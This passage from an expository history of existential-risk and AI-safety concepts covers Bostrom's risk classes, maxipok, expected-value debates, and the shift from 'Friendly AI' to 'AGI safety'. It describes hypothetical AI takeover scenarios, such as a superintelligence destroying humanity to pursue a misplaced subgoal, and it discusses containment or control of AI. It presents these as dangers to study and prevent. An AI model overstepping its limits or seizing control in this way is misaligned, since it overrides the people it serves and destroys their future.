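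A superintelligence with a mistaken goal counts as an existential risk. In Bostrom's example, one that is asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system, including the person who asked, into a giant calculator. If it left people alive but permanently imposed its faulty goals on the world, the loss of potential would still qualify.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

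Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. He took the names from T. S. Eliot's poem about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and from the title of a book about singularities in general relativity. Vinge had taken his metaphor from the same part of physics.

In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, either by accident or on purpose. Someone might release a virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills almost everyone it infected. Bostrom pointed to Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open scientific literature.

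In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman. For example, civilisation might collapse after using up the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach, which would leave the survivors without the means to rebuild.

A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a small part of what was possible and desirable. For example, suppose someone copies a person's mind into a computer, and the copy improves itself in the kind of runaway process that Good had described for machines. If the copy gets far enough ahead and stops anyone else from following, the future will reflect that one copy's selfish preferences.

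Bostrom admitted that identifying a shriek requires first deciding what is desirable. If a desirable future must include most people alive today, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would count as a shriek, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He called this a profound problem about value and did not try to solve it.

In a "whimper", the future is lost more slowly. For example, minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than animals do. Those that spent any resources on play, art or other "hobbies" would lose ground to those that spent everything on growth. The universe might end up full of activity that nobody enjoys, perhaps because nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom thought preventing this might require a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a democratic world government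 or a "friendly superintelligence".

Bangs are the only class he defined without mentioning posthumanity. A reader who did not share the transhumanists' hopes could easily accept that extinction would be a disaster but might wonder why failing to become posthuman would be one.

### Superintelligence in fourth place

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, though he meant the order as a starting point for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because he expected destructive self-copying machines to be much easier to build than defences against them. Nuclear war was second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and whoever runs it will switch it off. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, ahead of engineered diseases. Asteroids were tenth and runaway global warming was last.

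He listed the end of a simulation next to nuclear war, knowing that some readers would think this frivolous. He had argued elsewhere that the simulation hypothesis deserved a significant probability, and thought it would be dishonest to omit the risk until someone refuted that argument. He gave almost no weight to the danger best known from films, a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability.

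Bostrom also presented superintelligence as a remedy in the paper. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. By this standard, he thought getting superintelligence early was desirable. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once they had it, it could advise them on policy. Like Yudkowsky, he thought superintelligence would do more to make nanotechnology safe than nanotechnology would do to make superintelligence safe.

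### Why ordinary precautions would fail

Societies have learned to handle most dangers by suffering from them. Bostrom listed poisonous food, car accidents, earthquakes, epidemics and both world wars, and called even the worst of these "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not changed the long-term fate of the species. There would be no second attempt after an existential disaster, so people would have to foresee it and act before one had ever happened, although neither their instincts nor their institutions had developed to do this.

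He also described protection against existential risk as a global public good. If one country pays for a system to deflect asteroids, every other country is safer, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Future generations have far more at stake than the people alive now, but they cannot contribute or object.

From this he concluded that national sovereignty should not always protect a country from force. In his example, a laboratory has invented machines that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, and others will clearly soon be able to use the same technology to destroy the biosphere. Most countries agree to strict controls, but one refuses. If persuasion failed, Bostrom wrote, the others should be ready to use force, and perhaps to compensate the country's people afterwards. He thought that going ahead without adequate regulation would endanger the world more than firing several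 nuclear missiles at random. His argument depends on judging the danger correctly in advance, which he had called exceptionally difficult in the same paper.

Bracewell had complained that Leslie would not combine his separate risks into a total. Bostrom explained how to do it, by estimating the probability of each disaster and subtracting the sum from one, but he did not make the calculation either. He also considered indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of aliens, which might mean that advanced civilisations tend to destroy themselves. He did not rely on the doomsday argument, which he had praised highly in 1998, because he thought its conditions did not hold in our case.

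Bostrom's personal judgement was that setting the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent "would be misguided", though he gave no date by which the disaster would happen. In his 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he reported that people who had looked into the question typically put the total risk at 10 to 20 per cent for this century. He warned that such estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement, and in both papers he argued that even a much smaller probability would deserve attention.

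In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had studied "the life-habits of the dung fly" more than existential risks. Whether they had depends on what one counts. Bostrom himself referred to a "vast literature" on preventing nuclear war, and scientists had published a great deal on asteroids and epidemics. But there was hardly any work on existential risks as a whole category, which he had only just named.

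### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb for moral decisions, which was to maximise the probability of an okay outcome. He defined an okay outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". He accepted that there were other moral aims, but wanted people who cared about humanity as a whole to stop spreading their efforts over feel-good projects.

Maxipok differs from the better-known "maximin" rule, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. A remote physical catastrophe could kill everybody whatever we do, so the worst case always includes extinction. Maximin therefore implies that we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", since that is the best action if extinction is coming.

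One problem with maxipok is that it doesn't distinguish an okay future from a wonderful one. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a time when small groups of terrorists could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make every later period more authoritarian and 5 per cent less valuable. If a future in which humanity survives without this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice because it removes the risk of extinction.

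In a remark that MacAskill and Assadi quote, Bostrom said the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two. He thought many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because, for instance, an immortal dictator might never discover what is good, or might discover it and not care.

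A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, replied that most permanent changes with predictable effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it might have been. Those changes would already count as existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would try to prevent them. This reply may well apply to the worst dictators, but it does not apply to the world government, which would reduce the future's value by only 5 per cent.

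### New wording in 2013 and 2020

In the 2013 article, Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature" end of Earth-originating intelligent life or a lasting, drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". He added "premature" because everything will eventually die as the universe runs down. He calls humanity's end an "existential success" if humanity has by then achieved a reasonably large part of what it could.

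The word "desirable" stated openly the value judgement that had been implicit in the shrieks. Bostrom acknowledged that the concept was now "in part an evaluative notion", like democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but deciding whether a particular state is one may require a judgement about what matters in politics.

The grid also grew. Its severity scale now began with imperceptible harms, such as the loss of one hair. Its scope scale extended beyond "global" to harms that affect many generations and harms that affect all, or almost all, of them. Existential risks were the crushing harms in that last category. In 2002 the permanence of a harm had been part of its intensity, but now future generations were part of the population at risk.

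Bostrom also replaced bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four roughly corresponding classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He now defined them by "technological maturity", meaning abilities close to the greatest that anyone could feasibly achieve. This vocabulary suited the journal *Global Policy* better than "posthumanity" would have. His underlying view had changed much less, and he still thought that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. His examples of flawed realisation included a rich civilisation run by machines without consciousness, which would in a sense be uninhabited.

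Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or drift through space for a long time, but it can hover only briefly before it runs out of fuel and crashes. He thought humanity's present state was similarly temporary, so trying to preserve it would be a mistake even if safety were the only aim.

The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*), and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards Ord's and Bostrom's definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord did not mention extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and by "humanity" he meant roughly what Bostrom meant by Earth-originating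 intelligent life.

The shorter version depends almost entirely on the word "potential", which is hard to define. Greaves considers a world dictatorship that has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential is the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has not reduced it, because a wonderful future could still follow a successful revolt. Yet people who study existential risk want to prevent just such a takeover. Greaves therefore suggests understanding potential as expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. If a free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship is worth 0, the takeover reduces the expected value of humanity's future from nearly 100 down to 1.

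### A hundred million lives

The 2013 article also used expected value to argue that existential risk deserves priority over almost everything else. Bostrom started from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war with survivors, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years.

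Bostrom put numbers to this. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point means reducing it by 10^−8. The expected gain is

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

or a hundred million. An action that reduced the risk by this much would almost certainly make no difference to what happened. The calculation treats it as equal to saving a hundred million people for certain, because it multiplies the tiny chance of success by the enormous number of lives. It also assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life matters as much whether it takes place now or in a million years, and whether or not the person would otherwise exist. Bostrom presented these as simplifying assumptions and noted that very small chances raise unresolved problems.

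He then repeated the exercise for a future in which most minds run on computers throughout the accessible universe, which he thought could contain 10^52 lives. He gave this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and considered reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. The result should be 10^30 lives, but he gave it as a hundred billion times a billion, or 10^20. The error makes his answer ten billion times too small without changing his conclusion, which may make sceptics more uneasy about arguing from numbers this large.

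In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations like this are inflated because they focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in a particular period, ignore background risk and neglect how populations actually change. Suppose that humanity faces a background extinction risk of 10 per cent in every century. If it survives this century, it can expect to last for only about ten more, with about a billion lives in each. Extinction now would then mean losing 10^10 expected lives instead of 10^16, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in this century's risk would save about a hundred expected lives.

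The answer changes just as much if the danger eventually passes. Bostrom expected the risk to fall once people had founded many self-sustaining colonies in space, because a disaster on one planet could no longer kill everyone. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk soon drops to almost nothing and stays there for a billion years, the same reduction is worth about a million lives. The strength of the argument therefore depends mainly on whether the danger will ever pass, which is much harder to estimate than how many people the Earth can support.

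### Existential risk and "existential threat"

Bostrom's term resembles an older political phrase, "existential threat". According to Dictionary.com's entry for the phrase, it began to spread between the 1960s and the 1980s, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, and became much more common in the 1990s and early 2000s. After the attacks of September 2001, people called terrorism an existential threat to the West. By 2019, politicians were using the phrase for climate change and for each other, and Mark Zuckerberg had used it for a plan to break up Facebook. Dictionary.com made "existential" its word of the year, partly because of such uses.

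The phrase "existential threat" has long been part of Israeli debates about security. Winter, Michael and Shiloa (2020) report that Michael defines it as something that "significantly threatens the very existence of the State of Israel" and its role as a Jewish homeland. Michael includes military attack, but also the loss of a Jewish majority or of international legitimacy, so a state could succumb without anyone being killed. The HuffPost opinion piece *The Existential Threat* complains that people who use the phrase benefit from leaving it unclear whether they mean a threat to the state or to the lives of its inhabitants.

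Bostrom's term "existential risk" always refers to the future of all Earth-originating intelligent life, whereas an "existential threat" may be to a nation, a company or a set of values. The destruction of a state belongs in the local row of his grid, however terrible, unless it also ruins everyone else's prospects. "Threat" also suggests an enemy, but an existential risk can come from an asteroid or a programming mistake.

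The word "existential" suits the political phrase "existential threat" better than it suits "existential risk" in one way, because the thing under threat would normally cease to exist. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that Bostrom's category includes many cases where nothing obviously ceases to exist, but keeps "existential risk" for continuity. Even people who know the subject well mix up the two phrases. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejected Thorstad's criticism of the case for reducing existential risk, but called the cause "existential threat reduction".

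## How the names joined separate worries into one subject

By the summer of 2001 all four names existed, and most of the people who used them read the same mailing lists. The names complemented one another because each covered a question that another left open.

### An event, a mechanism, a stake and a task

| Name | What it named | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | An event | What would cause it, and whether to welcome it |
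| Intelligence explosion | A mechanism | What the resulting machine would do |
| Existential risk | A stake | Which danger to work on, and how |
| Friendly AI | A task | Why anyone should hurry |

Of these terms, "Friendly AI" depended most on the others. If machines improve slowly, and a faulty one can do about as much damage as a faulty lorry, its makers can recall it and try again. Keeping it friendly is then ordinary product safety. In an intelligence explosion they would get no second attempt, because the first machine to improve itself may be beyond anyone's control before its makers notice the fault. The idea of existential risk explains why that one failure would matter more than any number of recoverable ones.

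Friendly AI also gave the study of existential risk a research programme for one entry on Bostrom's list. His category included other disasters that nobody can do anything about, such as a hypothetical collapse of empty space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and is on its way here. The list also let Yudkowsky compare AI with other risks. He thought most people would have difficulty naming two or three existential risks, "much less eleven", and that someone who fled from one in panic might run into a larger one.

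The audience for Friendly AI was people who were already arguing about the singularity, mostly because they looked forward to it. Yudkowsky presented Friendly AI as the way to get there safely. He used the term "Transition Guide" for a Friendly AI that would take people through the singularity, and called it "humanity's emissary into an absolute unknown".

A reader who thought an intelligence explosion impossible had little reason to treat Friendly AI as urgent. The same reader could still worry about an engineered virus and call it an existential risk without believing anything about machines. This probably helps explain why "existential risk" was the only one of the four terms to become the name of a field.

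### One example in two founding texts

Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem also appears in Yudkowsky's book. At that point in his paper, Bostrom referred readers to "Friendly AI 0.9" (reference 35) for further analysis. Yudkowsky began circulating this draft among transhumanists on 18 April 2001. The web address Bostrom gave still placed it inside "Coding a Transhuman AI", the older document from which Yudkowsky separated it a month later. Bostrom cited the draft again in an appendix for the phrase "friendly superintelligence", which he wrote with a lowercase f.

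Yudkowsky called his version the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", after a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Someone asks an AI to solve the conjecture, and the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, killing everyone in the process. He classed this as a "subgoal stomp", in which a step towards a goal defeats the goal itself, and gave the everyday example of putting on your shoes before your socks.

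Bostrom's diagnosis closely matches one of Yudkowsky's. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who asks for a proof wants somebody to be able to read it, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. The proof is a subgoal, a means to something else. If the programmers make it the AI's supergoal, a goal it pursues for its own sake, the limits on the original wish disappear. Bostrom used the same technical terms, describing the error as elevating "a subgoal to the status of a supergoal".

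Perhaps neither of them came up with the example. Yudkowsky introduced it as one of the failures people most often asked him about, and the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says it possibly comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

They also drew different lessons from the example, which Yudkowsky treated as a design error and Bostrom as a danger to humanity. Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed AI could avoid the mistake, for instance by checking how many grams of matter a plan would affect and thinking much harder about the large ones. He expected plenty of harmless errors of this kind in the laboratory first, so that no one would be taken by surprise. He wrote that making the proof an AI's only supergoal would require "sheer gibbering stupidity". Bostrom's paper describes it as a mistake "we might make" and lists it fourth among the ways everyone could die.

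Yudkowsky's policy chapter in turn quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk and classes most forms of unFriendly AI as "bangs". Yudkowsky finished the book in June 2001, but the typeset edition his institute later issued dates Bostrom's paper to 2002, so he had presumably read the paper in draft.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both described minds that improve themselves, but neither reference list includes I. J. Good, who had named this process the "intelligence explosion". Bostrom cited Vinge's 1993 paper and Hanson's collection of comments on it, and Yudkowsky recommended Vinge's books. The four terms were therefore less closely connected in 2001 than they seem in hindsight.

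Two acquaintances who cited each other's drafts already shared the same worries, so their citations did not join separate ones. The harder test was whether anyone who studied asteroids or epidemics would accept AI as part of the same subject.

### AI in a book with asteroids and plagues

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Specialists wrote about the dangers they studied in three main sections, on risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Asteroids came under nature and nuclear war under hostile acts. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI appeared under unintended consequences, with climate change and pandemics. The editors had thus adopted his view that AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile, since they would have put the chapter under hostile acts if they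 had expected robots to rebel.

Yudkowsky (2006) began his draft of the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI was that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Later, in his most quoted sentence, he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. This time he cited Good's 1965 paper as a source for recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky had less research to draw on than most of the other contributors. An astronomer could summarise decades of work on impacts, and Yudkowsky could rely on a mature science in his other chapter of the book, on the biases that distort people's judgement of global risks. But he found almost no discussion of AI as a global catastrophic risk in the technical literature, so he had to argue from his own analysis.

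The shared heading gave his chapter a standing that the existing literature on its subject could not. Someone who bought the book to read about asteroids found AI treated as another subject for expert study. Sceptics might reasonably object that this made a speculative danger look as well established as asteroid impacts, which have left craters. But it also introduced the argument to scientists who would never have read a transhumanist mailing list.

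The book's title used "global catastrophic risk" instead of Bostrom's term, "existential risk". One definition from this literature says the broader term covers anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". It brought in people whom "existential risk" might have kept out, since a specialist in influenza, for example, could contribute without claiming that influenza would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

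The two circles continued to mix. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, discussed both how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and when an AI would deserve moral consideration. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) used Yudkowsky's term in the title of a philosophy journal article, *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They argued that machines might take control of the future without sharing human values, and that this could happen quickly because of recursive self-improvement or "computing overhang". An overhang would arise if computers kept getting cheaper while the right software proved hard to find, leaving a huge stock of cheap hardware ready to run that software once someone wrote it.

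### Three waves of existential risk studies

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date the start of "Existential Risk Studies" as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, from which they also took their title. They divide the field's history up to 2020 into three overlapping waves, each with its own definitions, values and methods. Many researchers have worked in more than one wave without necessarily feeling they had changed their minds.

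Transhumanists led the first wave. Earlier scientists had usually studied one kind of catastrophe at a time, but Bostrom's followers expected a future so large and so good that they had a reason to care about anything that might prevent it. Beard and Torres say this gave researchers a well-defined programme of tracing the steps from each trigger to the disaster and finding one to block. The two think the method works only when a few fairly simple paths lead to disaster, as with nuclear winter.

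The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that grew up after 2009 and whose members asked how to do the most good with limited money and time. They rated causes by how important and how neglected they were, and by how much progress extra effort could bring. Many concluded that they should give priority to controlling superintelligent AI. By Beard and Torres's account, AI scored well because far fewer people were working on it than on nuclear security or climate change, and not necessarily because members considered it the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

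Effective altruists then gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005. They also helped to start new centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Beard and Torres say this influx of resources was perhaps the movement's most significant contribution to the field.

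As the field grew, it attracted people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who make up much of the third wave. They study why a society is vulnerable as well as what might harm it. One of them, the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, distinguishes "sexy" risks from "unsexy" ones. She considers rogue AI sexy because it is sudden, belongs clearly to one discipline and appeals to people's pride in human ingenuity. Her unsexy risks include soil erosion and overfishing, which are slow, don't fit neatly into one discipline and result from ordinary people making a living.

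As more people used the term "existential risk", its meaning loosened. Beard and Torres quote the philosopher Adrian Currie, who describes it at base as "a threat to some thing's existence". That could include a threat to a nation or a company, which Bostrom's definition had excluded. For its bibliography, CSER counts a risk as existential if it causes human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, without requiring the collapse to be permanent.

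Beard and Torres count themselves as part of the third wave, so they are not neutral about the first two. They also date the founding of Yudkowsky's institute to 2005, five years late. They argue that Bostrom's 2002 paper turned attention away from people who might want to destroy the world and towards the technology they would use, and that Leslie's "risks from philosophy" received little attention for years. This is only partly fair, because Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list, although he did dismiss in a few lines the idea that humanity might be persuaded to stop having children.

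### Which names went on the door

If the phrase "existential risk" unified the field, it did so mostly without appearing in the names of research centres. Of the centres that Beard and Torres say effective altruism supported or founded, only Cambridge's uses it. The others' names refer to the future of humanity, the future of life, machine intelligence, "human compatible" AI or global priorities. Seth Baum, who founded another institute in 2011, chose "global catastrophic risk" for its name.

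The term "existential risk" was more useful for conferences and joint projects. Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative held a conference under that name in 2023. The proceedings include a paper by Yang and Sandberg (2022), *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. Collective intelligence is the study of how well groups of people, animals or robots solve problems. Yang and Sandberg argue that the outcome of many disasters depends on how well governments or scientists work together, and they apply this to AI, pandemics and nuclear war. A conference on any one of those dangers might have accepted the paper, but its main point is that they have something in common.

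### Would it have happened without the names?

If a good name were enough, the intelligence explosion would have had its own field by 1975, instead of decades of neglect.

The founding texts of 2001 and 2002 contain many terms that did not catch on. Yudkowsky's glossary, which is more than forty pages long, includes "wisdom tournament", an exercise in which an AI imagines being stupider and more biased than it is, to test whether it would still behave well. It also includes "Friendship structure", "Sysop" and "subgoal stomp". None of these terms lasted long outside the book. Bostrom dropped his term "shrieks" in 2013, and "maxipok" is still used mainly by philosophers debating the idea it names.

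The same people coined these words as coined "Friendly AI" and "existential risk", and the same readers saw them first, so reputation and audience can't explain why only some of them spread. Some may have spread partly because newcomers had to accept less before using them. To call something a "shriek", you need an opinion about which posthuman futures are desirable, but anyone who fears an epidemic can call it an "existential risk" after hearing the phrase once. The failures show that inventing a word achieves little by itself, though a word may still have an effect once people adopt it.

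The timing is harder to reconcile with the idea that the names mattered, because the literature was still small nine years after Bostrom published his definition. In July 2011, Baum (2011) compiled a bibliography on global catastrophic risk that he had tried to make comprehensive. It had 115 entries, including book reviews, popular articles and a piece of his own from the *Hawaii Reporter*.

In the following years, effective altruists brought money. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, made progress in AI visible to people who had never thought about it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose title uses none of the four names. A submission to the REF, the assessment of research at British universities, claims influence for a list of works, with that book first. "Nanotechnology" also went through a long quiet period, which ended when governments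 began to fund it.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found 3,437 documents on existential or global catastrophic risk in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works. That is about thirty times the length of Baum's list, but the comparison exaggerates the growth. Baum selected his entries by hand, whereas a database search also picks up papers that mention the search terms only in passing. Academic publishing as a whole also grew over the period.

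Counts like these are also weak evidence about names because they only measure how far the label has spread. If an epidemiologist who has studied deadly pandemics for twenty years starts to write "existential risk" in the introduction to each paper, the count rises although the research hasn't changed. An economist who works on nuclear famine and never uses the phrase isn't counted. People may also have adopted the label to get funding.

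Jehn and colleagues' method gives some idea of whether the label produced a single subject. They grouped documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two works as similar if they cite many of the same sources. This produced ten clusters, several of which match familiar dangers such as AI, climate change and pandemics. Researchers who work under the label therefore still seem to read mainly about their own danger, much as they did in the 1990s. This finding is not decisive, because the same method would probably divide any literature of that size into clusters.

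*Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes a Cambridge project to build a bibliography of everything relevant to existential and global catastrophic risk, whether or not the publications used those phrases. The project needed 51 people to assess 10,001 publications, and then trained a neural network on the results to suggest new ones every month. People can evidently find a literature that has no shared name, but only with a great deal of work that a keyword would have saved. According to CSER's *Contribute to an existential risk bibliography*, the project drew its volunteers from a group called the Existential Risk Research Network, so the term had already helped bring people together.

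Donors who want to compare causes similarly need to know where one cause ends and the next begins. The argument that AI was more neglected than nuclear security comes easily to someone who has both on one list, but it would hardly have occurred to an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985. The names seem most likely to have affected events by helping to determine which causes donors compared, rather than by creating the money, and AI did well in the comparison.

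This shows a need for some shared heading, and "global catastrophic risk" might have worked nearly as well as "existential risk". The choice between them probably affected how AI ranked. If the heading is about deaths and damage, a war that kills a billion people ranks near the top. Under Bostrom's "existential risk", such a war may not count if the survivors can rebuild, whereas a misdirected superintelligence would leave nobody able to. A donor concerned with permanent loss therefore has more reason to fund work on AI risk than one concerned with casualties.

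By the 2020s the vocabulary no longer depended on the people who had started it. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, and a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website, according to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). A year later Sundaram and Mani reviewed both terms in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), with help from staff at the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council.

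Neither term has become standard. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* lists "systemic risk", "Anthropocene risk", "synchronous failure" and "polycrisis" among the phrases that other researchers use for much the same worries. People who use the same term may also apply it to different risks. According to the World Academy of Art and Science's summary, the Global Challenges Foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and the AI that armies use to make decisions.

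## How "Friendly AI" gave way to "AI safety" and "alignment"

"Friendly AI" was losing support among the people who used the term most, even as "existential risk" was spreading to new fields. Many of these people read LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, and some of the earliest complaints about the term appeared there.

### What did "Friendly AI" mean by 2012?

Chris Hallquist's *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (May 2012) asked people to "taboo" the term, which means to stop using it for a while and say what they meant in other words. Muehlhauser's remark that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible" had puzzled Hallquist. The Singularity Institute's website defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity, and he could not see what was incoherent about that. He assumed that Muehlhauser meant something narrower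 and tried to work out what it was.

He found two more definitions. A paper on "Oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions, used "Friendly AI" for "AI systems designed to be of low risk". Muehlhauser and Salamon used it for an AI with a "stable, desirable utility function" (a rule that scores possible outcomes so that a machine can choose between them). These definitions cover different machines, since an AI with terrible goals might still be low-risk if its makers kept it locked up.

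Neither paper kept to its own definition. The Oracle paper argued that anyone who could design a friendly Oracle could probably design a friendly AI without an Oracle's restrictions. This makes sense only if "friendly" means having the right goals, because if it means low-risk, the restrictions may be what keeps the risk low. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, replied that they had meant an AI with a utility function. He had written "low risk" because he thought the challenge was to survive superintelligence, and that "all the nice stuff is easy to add on after that".

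Hallquist mainly worried that the ambiguity could take the place of an argument. Almost everyone wants AI to benefit humanity. If "Friendly AI" means both any AI that does so and an AI that maximises an ideal extrapolation of human values, people may accept the second project without hearing why it is the best way to get the benefit. Some critics had already taken the name in the narrow sense. In 2011 Mark Waser called his own scheme "Simpler, Safer, and Wiser than 'Friendly AI'", which would be an odd claim if the name covered any AI that turns out well.

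Muehlhauser answered with a hypothetical case in which a superintelligence can benefit humanity only by combining and extrapolating everyone's values, and nobody ever makes sense of that idea. Friendly AI would then be impossible, even though its definition sounded harmless.

Another commenter, PhilGoetz, thought the name was meant to get people to agree that Friendly AI was a good thing before they knew what it meant. A third, fubarobfusco, replied that nobody fully knows what the name of an unwritten algorithm means. To know in full detail what "quicksort" means, for example, is to know how to sort a list by that method. PhilGoetz answered that "Friendly AI" corresponds to the sorted list you want, not to the method of sorting it. He had the stronger argument, since people knew what alphabetical order was long before anyone wrote a sorting program.

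### Muehlhauser looks for a replacement

Two years later Muehlhauser, still running the institute, by then renamed MIRI, reviewed possible substitutes in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2014). He worried that "Friendly AI" made people think MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, and that it sounded whimsical for a serious research programme. Most of his candidates included "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, which means AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can do.

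| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI, or AGI safety | Easy to understand, and governments like to fund safety | May sound impossible, or like an accusation against other researchers |
| High-assurance AGI | Engineers already use the phrase for autopilots and Mars rovers | Nobody would believe in that much assurance for so powerful a machine |
| AGI control | Suggests containment, which most people find feasible | May sound like slavery if machines can be conscious |
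| Ethical AGI | None given | Sounds like philosophy, and suggests that choosing the goal is most of the work |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical" | Suggests cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics |

Muehlhauser considered what people would assume on first hearing each name. He thought containment probably would not solve the problem in the end, but said it was all right if people drawn in by "control" learned that later. A friend had warned that AI researchers would hear "AGI safety" as a claim that their own work was unsafe, but Muehlhauser had never met anyone who reacted that way. He settled on "AGI safety" as the name he disliked least.

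A commenter whom Muehlhauser calls Toby had a practical reason to welcome a change of name. He talked with parts of the British government about the risks of AGI, and said he could never use "Friendly AI" there without seriously undermining his points. He called the name "something of an albatross around our necks". He added that nobody had chosen it with officials or academics in mind, so it was no surprise that another name would suit them better.

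### "Safe" as a fighting word

The longest objection to "safe AI" evidently came from Yudkowsky, since Muehlhauser told its writer that he did not fault him for picking "Friendly AI" back in the day. (He added, "or was it Bostrom?")

Yudkowsky thought the term "safe AI" misrepresented the work, because it suggested that AIs are dangerous for some mysterious reason and that engineers can take an ordinary one and install a conscience or Asimov's First Law. In his view, the builders had to get the machine's goals right from the ground up, and no AI could be devoted to making paperclips but otherwise safe.

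He also called "safe" a "technophobic codeword". If somebody campaigned for "safe nuclear power plants", he argued, opponents of nuclear power would reply that no plant is really safe. Supporters would privately know this was true, and would suspect that the campaigner would keep raising the standard until nobody could afford to build a plant. Most of MIRI's supporters came from backgrounds friendly to technology, and Yudkowsky thought they had watched this happen with nuclear power, genetically modified crops and new drugs. To them, he wrote, "safety" meant "You must spend infinite money on infinitesimal risks."

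By contrast, he said, "Friendly AI" was meant "to just not sound like anything, more or less". He suggested that MIRI use a word from Greek or Latin if it wanted something more technical. Another reader offered "Certus-AI", which a third said was uncomfortably close to "certifiable".

Yudkowsky's account of the old name is hard to accept. In 2001 he explained that "Friendly" did not imply a human instinct for friendship, which he would not have needed to do if the word had no connotations. One commenter reported that people took "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that is your friend or one that obeys orders.

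Yudkowsky's complaint about "safe" was more substantial, but Muehlhauser answered most of it by distinguishing the adjective from nouns such as "safety" and "security". The security expert Bruce Schneier might refuse to back anything called "safe computing", as Yudkowsky had said, but he worked happily in "computer security". Safety and security are matters of degree, so nobody takes a department of road safety to be promising an end to crashes.

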